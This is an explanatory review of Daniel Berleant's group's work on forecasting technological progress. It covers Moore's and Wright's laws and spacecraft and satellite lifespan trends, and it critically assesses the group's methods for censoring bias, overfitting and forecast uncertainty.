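# Daniel Berleant's research on forecasting technological progress

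## What did Berleant and his students set out to measure?

Daniel Berleant, a professor of information science at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, has a doctorate in computer sciences and has published many papers on text mining and on calculating with uncertain quantities. Since 2017 Berleant has worked with students and outside colleagues on technology forecasting, mostly by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to a technology's past performance and extending it into the future.

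Their main test case is space exploration. The papers take up an old disagreement among people who follow spaceflight about whether it has stalled or is improving exponentially, as computer chips have. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021; first published in *The Space Review* in January 2019) collects opinions from both sides. A 2015 piece in the *Columbus Dispatch* lamented that human space exploration had stalled. In 2016, a blogger plotted crewed flights and concluded that human spaceflight was "winding down". Two other graphs, of the number of people in space, slope generally upward. One commentator, L. D. Roberts, thought that the pessimists were relying on the wrong measures, and most of the group's early work is a search for a better one.

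### Two laws, and when they agree

Moore's law began as an observation about chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 Moore lengthened the interval to two years. (Berleant and colleagues give 18 months to two years and cite the 1965 article for it, which runs later revisions together with the original. Nothing in their results depends on this.) In the generalised form that forecasters use, performance P grows exponentially with time:

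P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here P₀ is the performance at the start, t the number of years since then, and T the doubling time.

Wright's law has production in place of the calendar. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published a study of aeroplane costs in 1936, and the modern version of its formula is

P = B × N^w

where N is the cumulative number of units ever produced, and B and w are positive constants that differ between technologies. Each doubling of N multiplies performance by 2^w, so the percentage gain per doubling stays the same.

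The group's first paper on the subject, *Steps toward Quantifying Advancement in Space Exploration* (Hall, Berleant and colleagues, 2017), went back to Wright's article and found a narrower relationship than what is now called Wright's law. Wright related labour cost to the number of aeroplanes in a single order, with an exponent of 0.322, so cost falls 20% each time the order doubles (2^−0.322 = 0.80). Later researchers used total cost and the output of a whole industry instead. Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) that Wright studied better manufacturing of a fixed design, not new designs. His approach therefore fits deep-space probes poorly, since engineers mostly build them one or two at a time.

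The two laws can still give the same answer. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that they coincide when production grows exponentially, and the proof takes one substitution. Let cumulative production be N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt), with g the growth rate. Put this into Wright's law:

P(t) = B × N₀^w × e^(wgt)

Everything before the last factor is constant, so performance grows exponentially with time, which is Moore's law. The doubling time is T = ln 2 / (wg). If w is 0.5 and cumulative production grows 20% a year, then g is ln 1.2, or about 0.182, and performance improves by about 9.5% a year, doubling every 7.6 years. If cumulative production grows only 5% a year, the doubling time is about 28 years.

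If a factory makes the same number of units every year, performance still doubles at fixed intervals under Moore's law. Under Wright's law with the same exponent, performance grows with the square root of elapsed time, so the level reached in year 10 doesn't double until year 40, or double again until year 160.

If a technology's production does not grow exponentially, one law might hold for it while the other fails. Hall and colleagues thought space exploration might be such a technology. They planned to test both laws on it and check Sahal's condition. If the laws disagreed, they would either pick the more accurate one or find the weighted average that best matched the historical record.

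### What other researchers had found

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already tested six candidate laws against cost records for 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the early part of a record, forecasting the later part, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Wright's law did best. Moore's law came close behind on records that ran from 10 to 39 years, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. Production had grown exponentially for a wide range of the products, which is Sahal's condition. Forecasts got worse the further ahead they reached. *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a later paper on measuring technical advance, quotes the Nagy abstract's finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about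 2.5% for each year of the forecast.

A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. It also showed that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. This makes the weighted average that Hall and colleagues had in mind less promising, because averaging two forecasts helps most when their errors are unrelated.

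In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) studied 28 technical domains, and their results favoured Moore's law over Wright's. Hall and colleagues summarise the result as showing that Moore's law better describes long-run change across many designs, while Wright's approach may suit a single design in a single factory. In *How Predictable is Space Exploration?*, a master's thesis that Berleant supervised, Howell (2020) favours Moore's law for the further reason that Magee's group found exponential improvement in domains where production was not growing exponentially. Howell takes seriously the economist Kenneth Arrow's complaint that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance". Time does not cause improvement by itself, but Howell argues that it can stand in for effort if effort changes regularly over time.

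Hall and colleagues draw on Basnet and Magee to explain part of why technologies improve at such different rates. Basnet and Magee treat invention as the recombination of existing scientific and engineering ideas, so a bigger stock of ideas yields new combinations faster. Geometry explains some of the rest. If the components of a chip are made half as wide, four times as many fit in the same area and, by an old rule of thumb, each runs twice as fast, which gives eight times the computation. If a blast furnace is doubled in every dimension, its capacity rises eightfold but its cost, which roughly follows surface area, rises fourfold, so capacity per unit of cost only doubles.

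This evidence doesn't make it safe to assume exponential growth for spacecraft. The economist William Nordhaus, quoted in Scientific American, warned that such data sets leave out technologies that failed in the market. The data also cover a limited range of technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) counted reliable measurements for more than 30 domains, which together account for less than 15% of US patents.

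Other people produced all of these fits and the computing trends cited in the group's papers. Berleant's CV lists no paper or thesis whose title indicates a trend fitted to data storage or computing. Hall and colleagues recount Koomey's law, that the number of computations a machine performs per kilowatt-hour doubles about every 1.57 years, and Rock's law, that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), the group's review of the field, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and successfully forecast the next four years.

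Howell drew trend lines through data from other sources, including the cost of sequencing a genome and of solar power, to illustrate that exponential trends exist. The R² values (the share of the variation that each line accounts for) are between 0.91 and 0.996, but almost any series that climbs steadily for decades has a high R². US gross domestic product, one of the series used, has an R² of 0.99.

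The group itself has studied the lifespans of deep-space craft and Earth satellites, American and Soviet technology during the Space Race, women's participation in spaceflight and, in a 2024 dissertation by Thobani Chaduka, the survival times of cancer patients.

### Finding a proxy

Researchers can't measure "advancement in space exploration" directly, so they have to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Their choice can determine whether progress appears stalled or exponential.

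Berleant and colleagues describe several ways a proxy can fail. It can be irrelevant, like the reflectance of a spacecraft's exterior. It can show little or no change over time, as they found with the launch mass of spacecraft sent to other worlds. Processor clock speed climbed until the early 2000s and then levelled off because faster chips gave off more heat than they could withstand, even though computing kept improving by other measures. The number of cores on a processor began rising too late to reflect earlier decades of progress.

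It is fair to drop reflectance, which has nothing to do with progress. Dropping launch mass because it is flat is more troubling. If space exploration really had stalled, a good proxy would be flat, and a researcher who throws out flat proxies would never discover the stall. (There is a separate reason to reject launch mass, since engineers work hard to make spacecraft lighter.) A rising curve in a proxy chosen this way is weaker evidence of exponential progress than the same curve in a measure chosen beforehand.

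### The first attempt: a points system

Hall and colleagues began by tabulating about 180 contacts between spacecraft and bodies beyond the Earth, from missions that NASA ran or contributed to. They used NASA's website and filled in missing details from Wikipedia. One of the few rows they print puts Apollo 10 at the Moon in February 1969, though it flew in May, but this error doesn't affect the yearly total.

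They then gave each pairing of a mission and a body a contact score. An orbit counts for more than a distant flyby, and a landing for more than an orbit. Where several types of contact apply, the highest one sets the score: a mission that orbits the Moon, crashes a probe into it and comes home gets 13, the value of a return. They multiplied the contact score by a destination score:

| Destination | Score |
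|---|---|
| Earth, Sun | 0 |
| Moon | 1 |
| Venus | 2 |
| Mars | 3 |
| Mercury | 4 |
| Asteroids and comets | 5 |
| Jupiter and its moons | 6 |
| Saturn and its moons | 7 |
| Uranus and its moons | 8 |
| Neptune and its moons | 9 |
| Pluto and its moons | 10 |

Finally, they added up the products for each year and smoothed the totals with a ten-year lagging average, so each point on the graph is the mean of that year's total and the previous nine. They drew a trend line through the result but gave no equation or doubling time, so the graph gives no rate to compare with those of other technologies.

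A rate would have been hard to interpret because it would have depended so heavily on the weights. Any contact worth 2 points or more scores at least 20 at Pluto, where the multiplier is 10, and so beats the lunar return's 13. If the destination scores had run from 1 at the Moon to 2 at Pluto, the lunar return would have beaten a 2-point contact at Pluto by 13 to 4. Voyager 2 flew past Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, and its destination scores add up to 30, against 4 for four equivalent flybys of the Moon. Every mission to the Sun scores zero, whatever it achieved. The scores at the top of the scale also apply to very few craft. *4/27/18* (2018), the group's meeting notes, lists one mission to Uranus and Neptune and one to Pluto. There may be good reasons to score Neptune nine times as high as the Moon, but a ranking by difficulty gives only an order, and the shape of the curve depends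 on the distances between the ranks.

A yearly total equals the number of contacts times their average score, so it can rise without any advance in technology. If NASA's budget doubled and the agency flew twice as many copies of the same probe, the total would double. Failures do not lower the total, because Hall and colleagues left out missions that never made contact.

Smoothing is the smallest problem, because a lagging average of a true exponential keeps the same doubling time. With uneven data, though, a single year with 100 extra points raises ten consecutive values on the graph by 10 each, and the curve then drops in the eleventh year even if nothing happened that year.

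### Why the group turned to lifespan

Hall and colleagues had suggested looking beyond NASA and beyond missions that reach another body. Kodali, Duggirala and colleagues (2018) did both in *Travel to extraterrestrial bodies over time*, using data on all countries' missions to the Moon and planets and on satellites in Earth orbit. The paper is exploratory and presents summary facts and graphs. Including all countries removes the bias toward American missions, but mission counts still measure activity, which can rise or fall with budgets independently of the technology.

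Improving the points system risked overfitting, which is tuning a model so closely to past data that it predicts new data poorly. The 2017 index covers about 180 contacts and has eleven destination scores, a ladder of contact scores and a smoothing window, all set by hand. With that many adjustable settings, somebody who wants a smooth exponential can probably find one. According to the meeting notes *9/7/18* (2018), Berleant wanted to graph technical performance from the group's data in August 2018, but the space of possible parameters was large, and the group thought software should search it automatically. Three weeks later Berleant demonstrated a way to score the quality of a curve by adding up its dips. If fewer dips meant a better curve, a search on that score would have favoured settings that made progress look steady, whether or not it was.

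Berleant and colleagues still thought that indices with several parameters showed promise, but they chose a single, simple primary variable, spacecraft lifespan. They wrote that this avoids overfitting, and it largely does. Lifespan is measured in years, so nobody has to decide how much more a trip to Neptune should count than a trip to the Moon, and flying twice as many identical craft doesn't change the average. But the measure is narrow, because it counts how long a craft lasts and not what it does in that time. A probe that hits its target as planned after three days scores lower than a dull one that orbits for ten years.

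The group was looking at graphs when it chose its variable, though. Berleant showed some in early October 2018 that "seem to suggest accelerating change", according to the notes *10/19/18* (2018), and two weeks later the group was discussing regressions on flight durations. The article openly describes the strategy as a search for a variable "that shows a useful trend". Lifespan met that criterion, but unlike launch mass, it was not yet known for every spacecraft. Voyager 1 and 2, which left Earth in 1977, were still transmitting when the group drew its graphs, and nobody could say how long they would last.

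## How fast have spacecraft lifespans grown, and how far can the trend be trusted?

Some subjects in a survival study are still alive when it ends, so their full lifespans are unknown. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* calls this censoring, and it applies to the two Voyagers, which are still operating. A graph of lifespan against launch year leaves them out, so the average for 1977 comes only from craft that have stopped working. The problem is worse for recent launches. A craft launched three years ago can appear only if it lasted less than three years, which makes recent spacecraft seem shorter-lived than they are.

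Tsai and Berleant (2025), in *Trend Extrapolation for Technology Forecasting*, list 177 deep-space craft launched up to the end of 2022. Of these, 37 were still working, so their final lifespans were unknown. They also plot the data as it stood in 2000, and in that plot average lifespan rises over the early decades of launches, then drops sharply for the latest ones because the longest-lived of those craft had not yet failed.

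Berleant and colleagues called this bias "unfixable" and sorted spacecraft by the year they stopped working, so every craft on the graph has a complete lifespan.

### The fitted curves

Berleant and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the lifespans of deep-space craft and of Earth satellites. Later in 2019, Howell, Kodali and colleagues fitted separate curves for the US and the USSR in *Trends in technology development in the US and USSR during the Space Race*, published in The Space Review. In the table, Y is the year a craft stopped working, and the doubling times come from the printed equations.

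| Craft | Lifespan in years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All deep-space craft | 2^(−4.6642 + 0.13817 × (Y − 1959)) | 7.2 years |
| NASA-led deep-space craft, from 1992 | 2^(1.154 + 0.0576 × (Y − 1990)) | 17.4 years |
| American deep-space craft, Space Race | 2^(−6.9130 + 0.3873 × (Y − 1959)) | 2.6 years |
| Soviet deep-space craft, Space Race | 2^(−6.1794 + 0.2704 × (Y − 1959)) | 3.7 years |
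| Earth satellites | 0.549 × 2^((Y − 1957)/12.17) | 12.2 years |

The first curve covers craft that explored at least one body other than the Earth and the Sun. It rises from about two weeks in 1959 to about 11 years in 2018, but the data points rise steeply until the 1990s and then hardly at all. Berleant and colleagues suggest that either lifespans stopped improving or newcomers with short-lived craft pulled the average down. One newcomer was a privately built Luxembourg Moon probe that lasted about 11 days in 2014. To separate the two explanations, they looked at NASA's missions alone and found slower growth, with lifespans doubling about every 17 years. They chose this subset after seeing the overall curve flatten, so the 17-year figure describes the recent record and doesn't test a prediction.

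Wright's law fitted the deep-space data about equally well. The group numbered the craft in the order in which they stopped working, and added seven for the failed missions that preceded Luna 1, the Soviet Moon probe of 1959:

Lifespan in years = 1.143 × 10⁻⁵ × (number + 7)^2.528

Each doubling of the count of dead spacecraft multiplies lifespan by almost six. The RMS error is 2.459, against 2.485 for Moore's law, a difference of 1% that Berleant and colleagues thought might not be significant. They give no units, but if the errors are in doublings, like the scale of the graph, a typical craft's lifespan differed from the Moore's law prediction by a factor of 5.6 (2^2.485). That is very loose for predicting the life of any one craft. The count is also a poor stand-in for production, since a craft is counted only when it dies, and the Voyagers, built in the 1970s, still haven't been counted.

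The Space Race curves run from Luna 1 to Phobos 2, the last Soviet deep-space mission, in 1989. At the start, Soviet craft last about five days and American craft about three. American lifespans grow by 30.8% a year and Soviet lifespans by 20.6%, so the curves cross in 1965. The Space Race article treats the difference as a measure of how the United States "won". But if the American trend had continued to 2000, American craft would have had lifespans of 500 years by then.

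Changes in destination explain some of the growth. A probe reaches the Moon in days, and one designed to crash there stops working on arrival. In Tsai and Berleant's data, most lunar craft lasted less than five years, while some sent to Jupiter and Saturn lasted more than 20. Average lifespan can therefore rise because agencies choose more distant targets, even if their engineering stays the same.

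The satellite data are weaker. Berleant and colleagues used Jonathan McDowell's public catalogue, which did not record when a satellite stopped working. For most of the objects they included, they counted re-entry as the end of life. In low orbit, that date depends mainly on atmospheric drag, and a dead satellite can circle for years before it falls. They excluded the 42.68% of objects still in orbit, whether working or dead, and warned of "a potentially huge bias".

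Some of the objects were probably not satellites. The group counts one satellite whose lifespan ended in 1957, but Sputnik 1 stayed in orbit until January 1958 and Sputnik 2 until that April. The object that came down in 1957 was the rocket stage that had carried Sputnik 1.

The satellite result also contains a discrepancy. The text of the article and the abstract of Howell, Kodali and colleagues (2019), *Moore's Law and Space Exploration*, both give a doubling time of 15 years, but the printed equation divides the years by 12.17, which makes the doubling time 12.17 years. The difference is large over six decades. For 2018, the equation gives a lifespan of 17.7 years, while a 15-year doubling time would give 9.2.

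### How lifespans can rise without progress

Sorting spacecraft by the year they stopped working can make lifespans seem to grow when they haven't. Suppose, in a made-up example that is not from the group's papers, that from 1960 engineers launch two craft every year, one that lasts 1 year and one that lasts 10, and never improve either. Through 1969 only the short-lived craft stop working, so the mean lifespan of craft ending in a given year is 1 year. In 1970 the first ten-year craft stops, and from then on the mean is 5.5 years. If a researcher fits an exponential to the individual craft that stopped between 1961 and 1989, lifespan seems to double about every 17 years.

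Nobody can observe a ten-year lifespan in a programme that is nine years old. The early, steep part of the group's fits therefore reflects both real improvement and the rise in this limit as programmes aged, and the Space Race curves cover little besides that early part. The later flattening may also be partly due to the limit mattering less over time, a third explanation that Berleant and colleagues don't consider.

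It is hard to say how much of the growth is spurious. The made-up craft produce a doubling time of 17 years, far longer than the 2.6 and 3.7 years of the Space Race, which suggests that the start-up effect was not the only cause. But completed lifespans in the real data range from about a day and a half to 36 years, a wider spread than in the made-up example, and a wider spread can make the start-up effect stronger and longer-lasting.

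The re-entry data have the same weakness. An object that takes 20 years to fall back to Earth can't appear before 1977, no matter how well it was built.

### When predicted lifespan outruns the calendar

Howell and colleagues found a contradiction in their own satellite curve. After 2017, predicted lifespan grows by more than one year per year. By 2046 it exceeds the whole history of satellites. Subtracting the predicted lifespan from the end year gives the launch year that the curve implies:

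| Year satellite stops working | Predicted lifespan | Implied launch year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16.7 years | 2000 |
| 2030 | 35.1 years | 1994 |
| 2040 | 62.0 years | 1978 |
| 2047 | 92.4 years | 1954 |

If the trend held, satellites that died later would have to have been launched earlier, and those dying in 2047 would have left Earth in 1954, three years before Sputnik. This could happen for a few years if a batch of durable old satellites died together, but it can't continue.

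The breakdown dates also show that the group derived its contradiction from a doubling time of 12.17 years, so the "15 years" in the text is evidently a mistake. If predicted lifespan doubles every T years, it grows by one year per year when it reaches T/ln 2. For T = 12.17 that is 17.6 years, which the curve reaches late in 2017, and it overtakes the age of the satellite era in 2046. With a 15-year doubling time and the same starting value, the dates would be 2036 and 2072.

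Other curves have the same problem as the one for satellites. The deep-space curve passes its limit in 2017, and the American Space Race curve does so in 1981, within the period it describes.

Howell and colleagues called this a "conundrum" and left it to further research. In a passage quoted in a later paper from the group, they write that Wright's law "seems superior simply because" the Moore curve fails in 2017 and 2046, and launch years can't be used while longer-lived craft are still operating. They prefer Wright's law hesitantly, by elimination, and offer no evidence in the passage that it forecasts better.

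The satellite version of Wright's law postpones the contradiction. Its exponent is 1.04, so lifespan grows almost in proportion to the number of satellites that have ended. That number had been rising fairly steadily, which makes the curve nearly a straight line. Roughly 2,700 satellites would have to end in a single year before predicted lifespan grew by more than a year in that time. But the data are the same, sorted by end year, so the start-up effect remains.

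Berleant was already planning a better answer in May 2019, according to the group's meeting notes from that spring: a paper on converting end-date curves into launch-date curves. Tsai and Berleant set out the conversion, which the group calls Start Time End Time Integration, or STETI. They begin with exponential growth by launch year:

L = L₁₉₅₉ × 2^((launch year − 1959)/d)

Here L is lifespan, L₁₉₅₉ its value for craft launched in 1959, and d the doubling time. Since launch year equals end year minus lifespan, the same relationship by end year is

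L = L₁₉₅₉ × 2^((end year − L − 1959)/d)

They fit the second equation to completed lifespans to get L₁₉₅₉ and d, then put those values into the first equation to forecast lifespans from launch dates.

Lifespan now appears on both sides of the equation, which removes the contradiction. With k = ln 2/d, differentiating the second equation gives a growth rate of kL/(1 + kL) years per year, which is always below one. Exponential progress by launch year therefore doesn't produce an exponential curve by end year. The end-year curve is close to an exponential while lifespans are short but diverges from it as they lengthen. In 2019 the group had fitted the wrong type of curve to its data.

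STETI doesn't remove the start-up effect, though. Its equations give all craft launched at the same time a single lifespan and don't allow for a mix of short-lived and long-lived ones. Applied to the made-up craft, it would still show growth, because their mean lifespan by end year rises from 1 to 5.5.

### Better satellite dates

*Time Series Modeling of Lifespans of Earth Satellites* (Batthula, Segall and colleagues, 2020) uses dates, supplied by McDowell, on which satellites actually stopped working. The set has 5,610 usable records, 767 of them with estimated end dates. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly averages grows by 7.8% a year, doubling every 9.2 years. Its average error is 45%, and it fits the first half of the period better than the second. Despite the better dates, lifespans on this curve also start to grow by more than one year per year in 2017.

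In *Forecasting of a Technology Using Quantitative Satellite Lifetime Data* (2021), Batthula, Segall and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to average satellite lifetimes by year of failure from 1957 to 2020. The curve accounts for about 75% of the variation, and a further nonlinear fit has an average error of 25%. They estimate a lifetime of 2,560 days, or seven years, for satellites launched in 2021, and add that the figure "may have an error of 25% or less", which treats the average error as a maximum. They also apply a curve based on failure years to a launch year, though STETI was designed to handle the difference between the two.

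The estimate is also far from the group's earlier results. For satellites ending in 2021, the 2019 equation gives a lifespan of 21 years and the 2020 equation gives 17.5. All three figures come from records of the same satellite era, but the highest is three times the lowest. Anyone using a forecast from this work would need to know which dates, satellites and fitting procedure produced it.

### Counting the survivors

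Survival analysis can avoid the bias that Berleant and colleagues thought unfixable. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share of craft known to have reached each age that failed at that age. Multiplying the shares that survived each age up to a given one gives the probability of lasting past it. A craft still working at age six when its records end counts as a survivor up to six and then leaves the calculation. The method assumes that craft leave the data for reasons unrelated to how soon they will fail, which is reasonable if they leave only because the records stop.

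Suppose records for the made-up spacecraft end in 2000, and eighteen were launched between 1991 and 1999. Nine failed at age one, so estimated survival falls to 50% and stays there through age nine because no others have failed. Launches from the 1960s give the same result over the same ages, so the researcher correctly concludes that survival has not changed. Simple averages by launch year would have shown a drop in lifespan from 5.5 years to 1.

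*Start Time End Time Integration (STETI)* (2025), which applies the group's method to kidney cancer, objects that Kaplan–Meier handles censoring but doesn't directly address trends. Researchers can still look for a trend by grouping spacecraft by launch date and comparing the groups' survival curves. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020* (2023), from outside Berleant's group, did this for satellites and found that reliability had generally risen over 30 years. This is better evidence of real progress than any of the fitted exponentials, though it doesn't show that the progress was exponential.

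Batthula, Berleant's doctoral student, moved part of the way towards survival analysis. The dissertation, *Exploring Technology Advancement Over Time Using Lifespan as the Product Trait* (2022), calculates a half-life for the satellites launched in each year, so craft that are still working count as survivors. Batthula, Segall and colleagues, in *Future Satellite Lifetime Prediction from the Historical Trend in Satellite Half-Lives* (2022), give the formula:

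Number alive = scaling factor × 2^(−elapsed time/half-life)

The worked example uses the 43 satellites launched in 1961, of which 38 failed that year, three in 1962, one in 1963 and the last in 1972. The fitted half-life is 0.80 years and the scaling factor is 4.97. The scaling factor is the number of satellites alive at the start of the curve, so the curve begins with the five survivors and excludes the 38 early failures. It therefore describes how quickly the survivors failed, not how long a satellite launched in 1961 could be expected to last.

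A constant half-life also requires a satellite to be equally likely to fail at any age. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020* (2025) found that a Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change with age, consistently fit the records best. Because early failures could distort their results, Batthula and colleagues repeated the calculation in five ways. When they used only the first ten years after launch, half-lives stayed roughly flat until 1985 and then rose about exponentially until 1997. When they left out failures in the launch year, half-lives rose from the 1980s until 2012 and then fell, so neither calculation showed steady exponential growth from the start of the space age.

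The recent decline may be partly noise, since the latest launches have had few years in which to fail. Batthula and colleagues suggest that owners also have a commercial incentive to replace their satellites sooner, because the technology changes so fast. Some operators want satellites that last seven or eight years, and some customers want CubeSats (small standardised satellites) for six months. If this explanation is right, shorter lifespans could accompany faster progress.

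An outside reader had raised a related objection in a blog post the same month Berleant and colleagues' article appeared. *First Impressions of an Article on Spacecraft Lifetime* argues that Moore's and Wright's laws concern cost per unit of performance, which has little to do with how long a thing lasts. The generalised laws aren't restricted to cost, however, so they could still apply to lifespan. The post also argues, more convincingly, that smaller circuits are more vulnerable to radiation, so better computing could shorten a craft's life unless engineers add shielding or spare parts.

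Berleant saw the difficulty with small satellites too. The spring 2019 notes record a warning that lifespan alone "might stop working pretty soon" and Berleant's proposal to divide it by mass. Dividing by mass can reverse which satellite ranks higher. A 5-kilogram CubeSat that works for one year scores 0.2 years per kilogram, while a 2,000-kilogram satellite that works for 15 years scores 0.0075. The CubeSat's score is about 27 times higher, even though the larger satellite lasts 15 times as long.

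## Do more elaborate models forecast better than a fitted exponential?

A fitted exponential gives a single lifespan for each date, with no range around it, and its only input is the date. Between 2020 and 2025 the group worked on both shortcomings. Howell tried statistical time-series models. Peng-Hung Tsai, a doctoral student of Berleant's, added NASA's budget to the exponential and later trained a neural network.

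### Predicting a craft from its predecessors

Howell's thesis uses ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, which predict the next value in a series from earlier values and the errors of earlier predictions. The series is the lifespans of 113 deep-space craft, in order of launch. Howell converts each lifespan to a base-2 logarithm, so that a rise of 1 means a doubling, and fits a straight line to the logarithms, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential to the lifespans. The ARIMA model is then applied to the deviations from the line.

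The deviations from the trend have almost no predictable pattern. The simplest version of the model multiplies the previous craft's deviation by −0.041, so if that craft lasted eight times as long as the trend predicted, the forecast for the next one drops by only 8%. The model is therefore nearly the same as an exponential in which lifespan doubles every 14 launches. Because it counts launches rather than years, forecasting lifespan in 2035 also requires guessing how many craft will fly before then.

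Howell ran a hold-out test, fitting the models to the first 96 craft and forecasting the last 17. The three plain models had mean squared errors of 2.87 to 2.88, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.2. Adding a term that linked each craft to the one launched five places earlier reduced the errors to between 2.64 and 2.67, or a factor of 3.1. Howell suggests that the five-launch pattern may come from the positions of the planets, but this is hard to believe because five launches could take a few months in the 1960s and several years in the 1980s. The 8% reduction in error was measured on only 17 craft and may well be luck.

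The thesis lists all 17 forecasts and outcomes for the simplest model, so they can be checked further. The geometric mean is 3.5 years for the forecasts and 3.6 for the outcomes, so the trend was almost exactly right on average. But it did not help distinguish long-lived craft from short-lived ones. Predicting 3.6 years for every craft would have given a mean squared error of 2.61, slightly better than any of Howell's models, though nobody could have known the 3.6-year average in advance.

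Even the match in level needs some caution, because censoring biases this series too by leaving out craft that are still working. Howell argues that time-series models avoid this bias because they define each value in terms of previous ones, but no model can supply the missing lifespans. A trend that matches the lifespans of recent craft that have already stopped working is probably too low for all the craft launched in those years.

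Howell's models do supply ranges, and the ranges are sobering. For the next craft after the 113, the simplest model predicts 5.3 years, with an 80% range from six months to 55 years. The 95% range runs from 55 days to 190 years. All 17 withheld craft fell inside their 80% ranges, when three or four should have fallen outside. The likely reason is that lifespans varied more in the early decades, and Howell's method applies one average width to the whole record. (The thesis gives 1.44 as the multiplier for an 80% range. The right figure is 1.28, which is the one behind the printed ranges.)

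### Do shocks fade or accumulate?

After an unusually bad year, a technology may return to its old trend line, or it may keep improving at the usual rate from its new, lower level. The error bars on a long-range forecast depend heavily on which happens.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume that technologies don't return to the old line. They model the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift:

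y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ the drift, or average change per step, and n a random shock. The alternative is a fixed trend with temporary deviations e:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t)

In a random walk, every shock between now and the forecast date adds to the error. If the shocks are independent and each has standard deviation K, a forecast τ steps ahead has an error of K√τ, so the error at 25 steps is five times the error at one. If the data instead vary around a fixed trend whose slope is known, the error is the same however far ahead the forecast is. A random-walk forecast also starts from the latest observation, while a trend forecast starts from the trend line.

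Most of Farmer and Lafond's records were too short to test directly for a random walk. They preferred the random walk model because it forecast better than several alternatives, especially over short horizons. Pooling forecast errors from all 53 technologies let them attach probabilities to their predictions. For example, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

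The spacecraft record is long enough to test directly whether progress follows a random walk, and Howell, Berleant and colleagues (2021) did so in *Is technological progress a random walk?* They used the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which assumes a random walk and measures how badly the data fit that assumption. The p-value was 0.0473, just under the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the assumption.

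As a second piece of evidence, Howell's thesis reports a correlation of about −0.5 between successive changes from one craft to the next. That is the value expected from independent scatter around a trend, where an unusually long-lived craft produces a large rise followed by a large fall. In a random walk with independent shocks, successive changes would be uncorrelated.

The rest of their evidence is weaker. Howell and colleagues compared two models on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the model with a trend scored 472.78 against 501.13 for the one without. But neither model is a random walk, so the comparison shows only that lifespans have a trend. They also ran a hold-out test on the same split of 96 and 17 craft. They judged both the trend model and a random-walk model accurate, and preferred the trend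 model because its ranges were narrower. Narrower ranges are better only if outcomes still fall inside them as often as they should, and 17 craft are too few to tell.

The rejection of a random walk is less surprising than it sounds because each point in this series is a single spacecraft. If a lander crashes after three days, that doesn't reset the expected lifespan of the next probe to three days. In Farmer and Lafond's data, each point is the cost of a whole technology, and most of this year's cost carries over to the next. The quality of spacecraft engineering could still follow a slow random walk, hidden by large differences between individual craft, which would produce a correlation close to −0.5 anyway. Howell and colleagues also suggest that space exploration, which is mostly not commercial, may lack the cycle in which lower costs raise demand and higher demand lowers costs. Another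 possibility they raise is that some of Farmer and Lafond's technologies don't follow random walks either, but the records were too short to show it.

As a result, the forecast range in Howell's thesis doesn't widen for later craft. The 80% range for the 23rd future craft covers as many doublings as the range for the second. Howell left out uncertainty about the slope, but with 113 craft, including it would widen the range at that distance by only about 3%. The bigger danger is that the trend itself may change, as the deep-space curve seemed to do in the 1990s, and no formula based on past scatter accounts for that.

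### Adding NASA's budget

Time-series models don't explain why lifespans grow. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2021), in *Spacecraft for Deep Space Exploration*, tried to include a cause by adding government funding to Moore's law:

log₂ L = α + β₁t + β₂ log₂ S

L is the longest lifespan, in years, among the craft launched in year t, and S is a moving average of NASA's inflation-adjusted annual budget. The data cover launches from 1959 to 1999, since every craft from those years except the two Voyagers had stopped working. Tsai and colleagues fitted the equation with and without the Voyagers:

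| | Without Voyagers | With Voyagers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget averaged over | 9 years | 13 years |
| β₁ (time) | 0.0892 (p = 0.027) | 0.0823 (p = 0.050) |
| β₂ (budget) | 0.9365 (p = 0.029) | 1.0593 (p = 0.023) |
| Adjusted R² | 0.381 | 0.365 |
| RMS error, in doublings | 2.13 | 2.22 |

In the version without the Voyagers, lifespan doubles every 11 years at a constant budget, and a 10% larger budget is associated with a lifespan about 9% longer. Time and budget together account for 38% of the variation in lifespan, adjusted for the number of variables.

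These estimates are very imprecise. The printed statistics imply that the regression had only 30 data points, one for each year with a usable launch. The 95% confidence interval for the budget coefficient then runs from about 0.1 to 1.8, so a 10% larger budget could increase lifespan by anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The interval for the time coefficient corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 90 years.

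Tsai and colleagues report that their equation fits better than Moore's law, but this was almost guaranteed. The equation reduces to Moore's law when β₂ is zero, so adding the extra variable can't make the least-squares fit worse. They also tried averaging windows of 1 to 20 years and kept the one with the lowest error. The p-values aren't adjusted for this search, so they overstate the evidence for a budget effect. They ran no hold-out test. They plotted both models forward to 2020, but censoring had made the later lifespans useless for comparison.

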